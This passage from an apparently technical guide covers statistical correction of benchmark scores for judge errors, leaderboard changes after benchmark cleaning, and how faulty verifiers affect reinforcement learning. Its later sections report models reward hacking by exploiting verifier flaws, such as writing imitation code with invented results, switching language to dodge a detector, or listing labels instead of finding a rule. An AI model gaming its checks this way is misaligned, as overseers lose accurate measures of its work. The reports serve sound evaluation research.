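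In the 0.73 example with n = 1,000 and a human-marked sample of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the ordinary 95% margin on the recorded score is 2.8 points either way. Correcting the score widens the margin to 3.2 points if the error rates are treated as known, and to 6.5 points if their uncertainty is included. The corrected score is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 87%.

Most of that uncertainty comes from b, because most of the answers are correct. Lee and colleagues recommend marking a small pilot sample first, then splitting the remaining human marks so that m₀ is about (1/q − 1) × √(a/b) times m₁. Here that means marking about 42 wrong and 158 correct answers, which reduces the margin to 5.7 points.

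### Why each model needs its own error rates

A single estimate of a and b is valid for every model only if the scorer's errors depend on whether an answer is correct and not on which model wrote it. Otherwise the correction can make a comparison between models less accurate.

Applying the same error rates to both models makes the corrected gap between them equal to the recorded gap divided by (1 − a − b). As long as the divisor is positive, this can widen the gap between wrongly ranked models but never reverse their order. In the first section's example, two equally good models scored 0.794 and 0.73 because the scorer rejected more of the wordier model's answers. Correcting both scores with the wordier model's rates increases the false gap from 6.4 points to 7.5.

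Fiedler found the same problem in the comparison of Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
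| Corrected with each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

The shared correction used Qwen's rates. For those rates, 1 − a − b was about 0.38 in biology, so the correction nearly tripled an error that was already in the wrong direction. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but 1 − a − b was close to zero for Gemma, so the biology interval was too wide to be useful.

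Fiedler recommends comparing 1 − a − b between models before using the same error rates to correct their scores. A clear difference rules out shared rates, but failing to find one does not make them safe to use. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead when the models were almost tied.

### Combining a few human marks with many automatic ones

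Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a score. People mark a random sample of a model's answers, and the scorer marks the same sample and a much larger set. The estimate starts from the human marks and adjusts for how the sample differs from the larger set:

p = h + λ(q − s)

Here h is the share of the sample that people pass, s is the share of the sample that the scorer passes, and q is the share of the larger set that the scorer passes. Suppose people pass 79% of the sample, while the scorer passes 72% of it and 73% of the larger set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 79 + (73 − 72) = 80%.

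The weight λ controls how much the automatic marks count. A version called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. If the scorer is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human marks alone. It therefore avoids the near-zero divisor that makes the other correction unstable.

The next table compares the methods for a model with a true success rate of 80% and a scorer with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. The scorer marks 1,000 answers, and people mark another 200 chosen at random.

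| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±5.5 |
| Error-rate formula | ±5.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.7 | ±4.1 |

The error-rate formula is slightly worse here than using human marks alone. With unlimited automatic marks, its margin would fall to 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues found that in that ideal case, if the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the formula beats human marks alone only when the judge's accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, the formula helps only for models with true success rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

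Prediction-powered inference can be biased if the human-marked sample doesn't resemble the answers being scored. Suppose the lenient judge from the first section (a = 0.30, b = 0.10) scores a model that is right half the time. If 75% of the answers in the human-marked sample are correct, perhaps because it came from an easier test, the estimate with λ = 1 is 60% instead of 50%. The error-rate formula is still unbiased if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. An analyst who can draw a fresh random sample for each model should therefore usually prefer prediction-powered inference, while the formula is useful when the human marks come from an older set.

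Neither method fixes an unreliable judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points (5.9 to 23.7), when the true lead was 4.8. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes using automatic labels only where a classifier predicts that the judge and people will agree. In its data, GPT-5.2 agreed with people in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons, which left many labels to filter out.

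### The interval for the 1,000-item audit

The earlier audit example, which corrected a score from 70% to 69%, needs neither method because the analyst sampled directly from the passes and failures.

The uncertainty comes only from the passes, because the analyst read every failure but only 100 of the 700 passes. Ten of those 100 were wrong, and the 95% margin on that 10% error rate is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or 5.9 points. Passes make up 70% of the benchmark, so the margin on the whole score is 0.7 × 5.9, or about four points. The 95% interval for the corrected score is therefore about 65% to 73%.

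This interval includes the recorded score of 70%, so the audit does not show whether the many scoring errors it found raised or lowered the score overall. To halve the margin, the analyst would have to read about 260 of the 700 passes. The four-point margin applies only to these 1,000 items, and it would be nearly five points for similar questions in general.

### Rankings on GSM8K and two coding benchmarks

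Cleaning a benchmark can change the overall level of scores, the ranking of the models, or both. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest among the models tested on GSM8K before the benchmark's revision and second highest after it.

A move that large is possible when many models score close together near the top. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers. One model answers 98% of the other 950 correctly and happens to match five of the wrong references, for a total of 936. A second model answers only 96% of the 950 correctly but matches 30 wrong references, for a total of 942. The second model leads, but removing the 50 faulty questions puts the first ahead, 931 to 912.

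Removing flawed tasks from coding benchmarks changed scores more than rankings. Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged for major or minor issues and recalculated the public leaderboards. Average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The paper writes these gains with a percent sign, but they are percentage points, since its appendix counts a rise from 79.2% to 90.8% as 11.6. Removing only the tasks with major issues raised SWE-bench Verified scores by about five points.

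The table gives scores and ranks for some of the submissions, which each combine an agent with one or more models.

| Submission | Original | Without major issues | Without major or minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
| Warp | 75.6% (11th) | 79.7% (15th) | 88.3% (4th) |
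| **Terminal-Bench 2** | | | |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 82.2% (1st) | 87.7% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
| ForgeCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% (5th) | 83.3% (7th) | 85.9% (12th) |
| Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% (7th) | 83.8% (5th) | 89.5% (2nd) |

The leader stayed the same on both benchmarks, but the order below it depended on the removal rule. Warp fell four places under one rule and rose seven under the other. Under the stricter rule, less than a point separated fourth place from fifteenth on SWE-bench Verified, so chance could easily explain much of the movement. The changes on Terminal-Bench 2 were larger. ForgeCode gained 7.5 points with Gemini while Droid gained 12.2, so the flagged tasks had hurt Droid more.

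Removing any set of tasks that models fail more often than average raises the average score, so a higher score after cleaning does not prove that the removed tasks were defective. If a model passes 80 of 100 tasks but only 10 of the hardest 20, deleting those 20 raises its score to 87.5% even if all of them are sound. Wang and colleagues found that their auditor flagged many tasks that agents had passed as well as ones they had failed, which weakens this objection. However, the stricter rule still removes tasks that a competent person could have worked out. The five-point rise is the better estimate of how much serious defects lowered SWE-bench Verified scores, though it still includes the effect of the auditor's false alarms.

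### The CORE-Bench regrading

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard rose from 42% to 95% after two changes, described in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs the leaderboard. Switching from the team's standard scaffold to Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. Scoring errors therefore account for about 17 points of the 53-point increase.

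The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave identical results, the range had no width, so the scorer rejected answers that differed only by tiny rounding errors. Some questions also had several reasonable interpretations. The team regraded by hand, marking eight tasks as correct, and removed one task because the link to its dataset was dead.

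The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The original score was 35 out of 45, so eight more passes and one fewer task would give 43 out of 44, or 97.7%, but the reported 95.5% is 42 out of 44. A list of the old and new marks for each task would have resolved the discrepancy.

The team regraded only this agent. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows the validated score beside the top entry and automatic scores for all the others. Regrading did not change first place, because Opus 4.5 with Claude Code already led by about 16 points. Even if the scorer had wrongly failed the runner-up on all eight tasks, the runner-up would reach only 36 out of 44, or 82%. The order below first place is less certain, because the third-place entry could rise from 51% to 70% and pass the runner-up if the runner-up gained nothing.

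Nadgir and colleagues later audited the benchmark more fully and found 20 tasks with shortcuts and 15 with errors, so some of the passes in the 95% may have been undeserved. On their revised 39-task version, Opus 4.5 scored 90% with Claude Code and 82% with the standard scaffold. The gap between the scaffolds shrank from 36 points to 8, but the repairs may not be the reason, because ten of the tasks were new. For the newer Opus 4.6, the standard scaffold scored higher, with 100% to Claude Code's 92%, but the intervals for those two scores overlap because there are so few tasks.

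### What a published correction should contain

A correction should let a reader reproduce the new scores and see which conclusions have changed. That requires:

- **Every changed item.** List the item's identifier, the defect, the evidence, the old and new reference answer or test, and the reason for repairing or removing it. List disputed items separately.
- **How the audit chose what to read.** Give the number of passes and failures reviewed for each model, the reviewers' qualifications and any interest they have in the result.
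- **Old and new scores for every model.** Use the same items and scoring rules for all of them, and mark any model that nobody could rescore. If the removal rule is debatable, give the results under a stricter and a more lenient one.
- **The statistical correction, if there is one.** Name the method, and give each model's error rates and the number of human marks behind them. State which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.
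- **The effect on the ranking.** Report changes in order separately from changes in level, and identify the models that are too close to rank.
- **Version numbers for the benchmark, scorer and agent software.** Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of the Codex software than with a later one.

A new version number also helps readers avoid comparing old scores with new ones. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in business software, records the version used for each result and says its table is not a definitive ranking because the versions differ. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor suggests small releases that only fix known faults, so that developers need to rerun only the repaired tasks. Combining the new results with the old ones is valid only if the models, agent software and settings have stayed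 the same.

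## Using error analysis to improve training

An audit can also show a developer what to change in a model's training. But only some recorded failures are reasons to change it, and an inaccurate scorer can do more damage when its scores are used as training rewards than when they are used only in a benchmark.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Confirmed cause | What to repair | When to change the training |
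|---|---|---|
| The scorer rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | The parser, tests or judge | If the same scorer also supplies training rewards |
| The question is unclear or its reference answer is wrong | The item | If the training data contains the same defect |
| A tool broke or a limit cut the model off | The environment | Not before rerunning the model in a working one |
| The model repeats an error on sound items | The training data or the reward | Now |

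Extra arithmetic problems will not help a model that loses marks only for writing "24.0" instead of "24". If the answer key is wrong, training on it teaches the model the mistake.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much defective training labels reduce model accuracy on BIRD, a dataset for translating ordinary questions into database queries. They sampled 600 training items. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and together they found errors in 372 items (62%). Across five models, training on the original labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

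### One false rejection in a group of eight

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each training question several times, a verifier gives each answer a score that serves as its reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A false rejection therefore withholds the reward from a correct answer, and a false acceptance rewards a wrong one. If the verifier gives zero to both "I don't know" and wrong answers, it also rewards guessing, as accuracy does in a benchmark.

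A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and two answers are correct. With accurate marks, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier rejects one of the correct answers, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331.

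| Answers | Advantage with accurate marks | Advantage with one false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer that the verifier accepts | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Correct answer that the verifier rejects | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Each of the six wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.38 |

Training discourages the correct answer that was rejected as strongly as the six wrong ones. If the two correct answers differ only in format, the model learns to prefer the format that was accepted.

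On a harder question, the model might get only one of eight answers right. If the verifier rejects that one, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. On an easy question where all eight answers are correct, the model would also learn nothing if the verifier scored them accurately. But if the verifier wrongly rejected one, that answer would get an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven would get +0.38, so everything the model learned from the question would come from the verifier's mistake.

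### Repairing false rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a popular rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of the answers they judged correct found only one mistake. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, not the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. The most common causes of the wrongful rejections were words in the answer, formatting and differences in notation.

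In early training, the verifier marked all eight attempts wrong for 50% of the questions, but the language models marked all eight wrong for only 35%. For the other 15% of questions, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once but received no reward.

TinyV is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. It added 6% overhead to training. Xu and colleagues trained two models with and without it, then tested them on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check by rule, and on three ordinary mathematics tests.

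| Model | Verifier in training | HardVerify-Math | Average of the other three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules only | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules only | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

Most of the improvement was on the hard-to-check questions. However, the other three tests used the same rule-based verifier. If training with TinyV led a model to give more correct answers in formats that the rules reject, their scores would not reflect the improvement.

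Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a rule-based verifier almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average. This rejection rate rose as the answering models became stronger. Having a small model recheck the rejected answers during training raised the trained model's average on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by about 26%.

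The researchers then fine-tuned a small verifier to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. Yet the model trained with it averaged only 55.6 at its best checkpoint, because the model had learned to exploit patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted, which is known as reward hacking. In further tests, empty characters and garbled text fooled verifiers that write out their reasoning. A verifier that outputs only a verdict was harder to fool, and the researchers saw no reward hacking when they trained a model with it.

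*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes another case in which accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to how much a verifier would help in training. One specialised verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, but using it for rewards improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

If a verifier errs at random, its effect on training depends on J = 1 − a − b, where a is the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. Scoring errors shrink the gap between two models on a benchmark by the same factor. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model still learns when J is positive, but more slowly. When J is zero, learning has no consistent direction, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate the model's output. The mix of errors also matters. In code-writing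 experiments with J at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the marking was accurate.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random errors by training Qwen3 8B to write short programs. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a group of answers. This reverses the sign of each advantage A, so the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, which keeps the correct sign when p is below 0.5. The model's average score late in training was within one point of the score it reached with accurate results for p up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible.

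Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added deliberate faults to an otherwise perfect verifier for decimal arithmetic. Without these faults, the model reached about 86% accuracy.

| Fault in the verifier | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
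| Rejects every answer in English | Slower learning, after the models found ways around the rule |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off at about 64% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell to under 1% |

Under the second fault, a Qwen model began answering in Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. The models could recover from these false rejections because a correct answer in the right form still earned a reward.

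The two trigger words had different effects because they usually appear in different kinds of answer. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic, but the model rewarded for "python" learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues quantify this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give answers containing the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually led to a plateau when it was positive.

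The verifier's error rate before training did not predict the outcome. A verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number produced a plateau. One that accepted errors on only one side made fewer false acceptances at the start but gave worse results, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

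Natural faults can be just as damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that gave credit for openings typical of a reasoned answer. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". Other false acceptances did little harm. Weak tests on a set of short programming tasks raised the training reward by about eight points without affecting accuracy on held-out tasks. Auditing 16 sample solutions per task was enough to predict which tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false acceptances.

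An analyst has to measure a verifier's errors on the model's own outputs, both early and late in training. Reading the highly rewarded answers is particularly useful, because any exploit the model has newly discovered will appear among them.

### Why some models improved under random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve even when its rewards were unrelated to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

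One explanation is that the model had already seen the answers (contamination) and the random rewards made it more likely to recall them. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training experiment with a new benchmark and found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same contamination pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

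Another explanation concerns the training method, GRPO, which limits, or clips, how far each update can change the probability of an answer. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in code, which often helps it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model more certain of its existing answers. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's training data cannot explain. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the cause remains disputed.

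Shao and colleagues reported large gains from training on incorrect labels. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of those labels were correct, because some problems had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. After they removed the correct labels, a model trained on the remaining ones scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and no higher than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. They also tried five training methods designed to cope with errors or stabilise learning, but none did better than ordinary GRPO when half the labels were wrong.

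The experiment with incorrect labels is consistent with the successful training with random errors. Random errors favour a different answer each time and partly average out, but a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer on every attempt. The wrong labels here came from the model's own mistakes, so it was already likely to give those answers.

### Building data around a weakness

After confirming a model error, an analyst collects or generates training examples that address it. The analyst starts with a weakness profile, a list of the kinds of task on which the model does badly. The categories need the same checks as any other error taxonomy, because if the labels are unreliable, the new data would address the wrong problem.

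In *EvalTree*, Zeng and colleagues (2025) build a profile of a model's weaknesses by arranging a benchmark's items into a tree of abilities. A broad branch such as geometry divides into narrower ones, each with a description and a set of items, and the profile lists the branches where the model does poorly. In their experiments, collecting training data for these weaknesses improved models more than other ways of choosing the data.

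Small branches can look weak by chance. If a model passes 60% of items whatever their subject, it will pass four or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time. A profile with 40 ten-item branches would then show about seven weaknesses that don't exist. Testing each suspected weakness on new items takes less work than collecting training data for all the suspected weaknesses.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which of 18 models pass and fail them, giving only a small weight to the tasks' wording. It produced 25 groups from 1,253 difficult tasks, and most groups mixed tasks from several benchmarks.

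To test the groups, Saban built them without one model's results, then ranked that model's weaknesses using a small sample of tasks. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the estimated ranking correlated at 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.34 for a random sample and 0.64 for a sample spread across benchmarks. With 500 tasks, this advantage disappeared and several other methods did better.

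Saban then had GPT-5.4 write new tasks for the groups and kept 1,203 of the 2,424 candidates. This shows that a profile can guide data generation, but not that training on the new tasks would improve a model. The choice of source tasks is also risky, because 836 of the 1,253 were tasks that every frontier model used in the selection had failed, and broken items are common among such tasks. Grouping tasks by shared failures would put broken items together, and a generator might then copy their defects into the training data. Each group needs an item audit before anyone uses it as a template.

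### Comparing targeted data with ordinary data

To find out whether targeting helped, a developer has to train another copy of the model on the same amount of untargeted data. Suppose a model scores 60%. One copy rises to 66% after training on 5,000 targeted examples, and another rises to 64% after training on 5,000 untargeted ones. Four of the six points gained came from extra training, and targeting added only two.

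Xu and colleagues similarly trained the same models on 5,000 problems that the rule-based verifier had trouble marking and on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers, using the same verifier for both. On HardVerify-Math, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.6 points higher after training on the hard-to-mark problems than after training on the easily checked ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.8 points higher. On the other three tests, the first model gained 1.6 points on average and the second lost 1.6. Half of HardVerify-Math came from the same collection as the hard-to-mark training problems, so part of the advantage may reflect familiarity with that collection.

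Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose Greek study illustrated several parser faults, at first attributed their models' lack of improvement in accuracy to the training data. They built five more versions of the training set, but none gave a gain larger than the variation between training runs. Selecting the best examples did not help either. A model trained on the 15,607 examples with the highest scores for well-structured reasoning averaged 69.5, the same as one trained on all 62,562, while one trained on 15,607 random examples averaged 69.0.

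Data aimed at a simpler failure seemed to work better. The Greek version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS left out the requested answer line in 70% of its responses. The researchers added short examples that ended with the line, which made up 2% of the training data, and the rate fell to 26%. They compared the new model with the unrepaired version, but not with one given 2% more ordinary data. Changing only the random seed moved the same rate between 3% and 41% in a Qwen model, so a repeat run would make the result more convincing.

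Adding a few examples of a required format is much easier than teaching a model to reason better, so the evidence that targeted training data helps is stronger for narrow, well-defined faults than for broad weaknesses such as "logic".

### Training against shortcuts

If a model passes by using a clue instead of doing the task, a developer can change the training so that the clue no longer works. Researchers developed most of the methods for doing this around 2019 and 2020, for small classifiers trained on a single dataset.

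**Counterfactual examples.** Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people edit each text just enough to change its correct label. For example, editors turned a positive film review into a negative one while keeping most of its words. A classifier trained on both versions cannot rely on the shared words to predict the label. Editors have to be careful, because if they always add "not", that word becomes a new clue to the label.

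To reweight the training data, a developer can train a biased model that sees only the clue, such as the hypothesis without the premise, and then train the main model with less weight on the items the biased model gets right. If each item's weight is one minus the probability the biased model gives the correct label, an item with a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.1 and an item with 20% gets 0.8. Mislabelled items also gain weight because the biased model gives their recorded labels low probability, so the developer needs to check the labels first.

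**Ensembles with a biased model.** The developer trains the main model while multiplying its probabilities by those of the fixed biased model. Suppose there are three labels and the main model starts with no preference. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, the combined probability is also 80%. The training push towards that label is proportional to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the clue is misleading and the biased model gives the correct label only 10%, the push is 0.9. The main model therefore learns mostly from items where the clue fails. The developer discards the biased model after training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, reported a 9-point gain from this kind of training on an adversarial question-answering test.

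When a model fails a challenge set such as HANS, its training data may have a gap, or the model may have difficulty learning the task at all. To distinguish these causes, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on a small number of challenge items and tested them again. If a model quickly learns to solve other challenge items and does as well as before on the original benchmark, its training data probably lacked such cases. If it still fails the challenge set, the weakness is harder to fix. If it improves on the challenge set but gets worse on the original benchmark, the two may label similar items differently, or the model may have learned a rule that works only on the challenge set.

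Current language models learn from far more varied data, so the old scores are a poor guide to how they behave without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on narrow data can still teach them shortcuts, as it did with the judges that learned to look for where an agent's written reasoning stopped. A large model may quickly learn the challenge set's own artefacts, so even brief fine-tuning needs a test set written by different people or by a different method.

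In reinforcement learning, shortcuts often come from flaws in the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models had to find a rule, but the verifier tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. A stricter verifier that closed this loophole kept the reward close to the true success rate throughout training.

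Models can also inherit shortcuts from other models' outputs. In another experiment in the survey, six models first learned from a stronger model's solutions, of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the solutions by whether they solved the task, rather than whether they passed the faulty check, removed the inherited cheating.

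### Fresh items and separate tests

Measuring improvement on the same failures that guided the training can overstate it, because some of those items would have become passes anyway. A model with a 30% chance of solving each of 100 items will fail about 70 on one run. If it attempts those 70 again with no further training, it will pass about 21. Developers should therefore also rerun the original model on the failed items, and the main comparison should use new items that nobody consulted when choosing the training data.

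New items in the same style may still test only whether a model has learned a narrow lesson. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which is quite different from facing one, reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

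Separate tests should cover abilities that the training was not supposed to change, and they should measure more than the first attempt. Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on wrong labels solved more problems than its starting version when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had several. The training had made some answers more likely while reducing the range of problems the model could solve.

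### Several seeds and a random-reward control

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned the same Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the weights added in fine-tuning and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had measured between their training methods, and they withdrew five conclusions.

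The number of training runs needed for each version is approximately

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the difference the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. In the Greek study σ was 4.4 points, so detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs of each version, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, but they are enough to show that a single comparison is unreliable.

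One accuracy result held up over many runs. Six Qwen models trained only on examples with written reasoning averaged 73.6, while nine also trained on ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. The runs used different versions of the data, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The result was reversed for Gpt-OSS, but there was only one run of each kind.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model that had left out the requested answer line in 24.1% of its responses. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, whether the line was present and whether the response finished within the length limit. Before training, they tried 28 ways of cheating the reward. Three worked on an early draft of it, including fluent Greek text with no calculation. They also trained a control with random rewards, using the same questions and number of steps.

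| | Before | Random rewards | Designed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses missing the answer line | 24.1% | 22.1% | 2.5% |
| Responses with the answer misplaced in the reasoning | 3.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 74.0% | 77.2% |

Qwen models had improved under random rewards in other studies, but they barely changed in this control, so the designed reward is the likely reason for the better formatting. Before training, the researchers set targets of below 10% for missing lines and at most 1.5% for misplaced answers, and the model met both. They do not claim the 3.5-point rise in accuracy as a gain, because it is smaller than the variation between seeds.

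The researchers tested each reward with only one seed, so they did not measure how much reinforcement learning results vary between seeds. Testing both the designed and random rewards with a few more seeds would show how reliably the method repairs the format.
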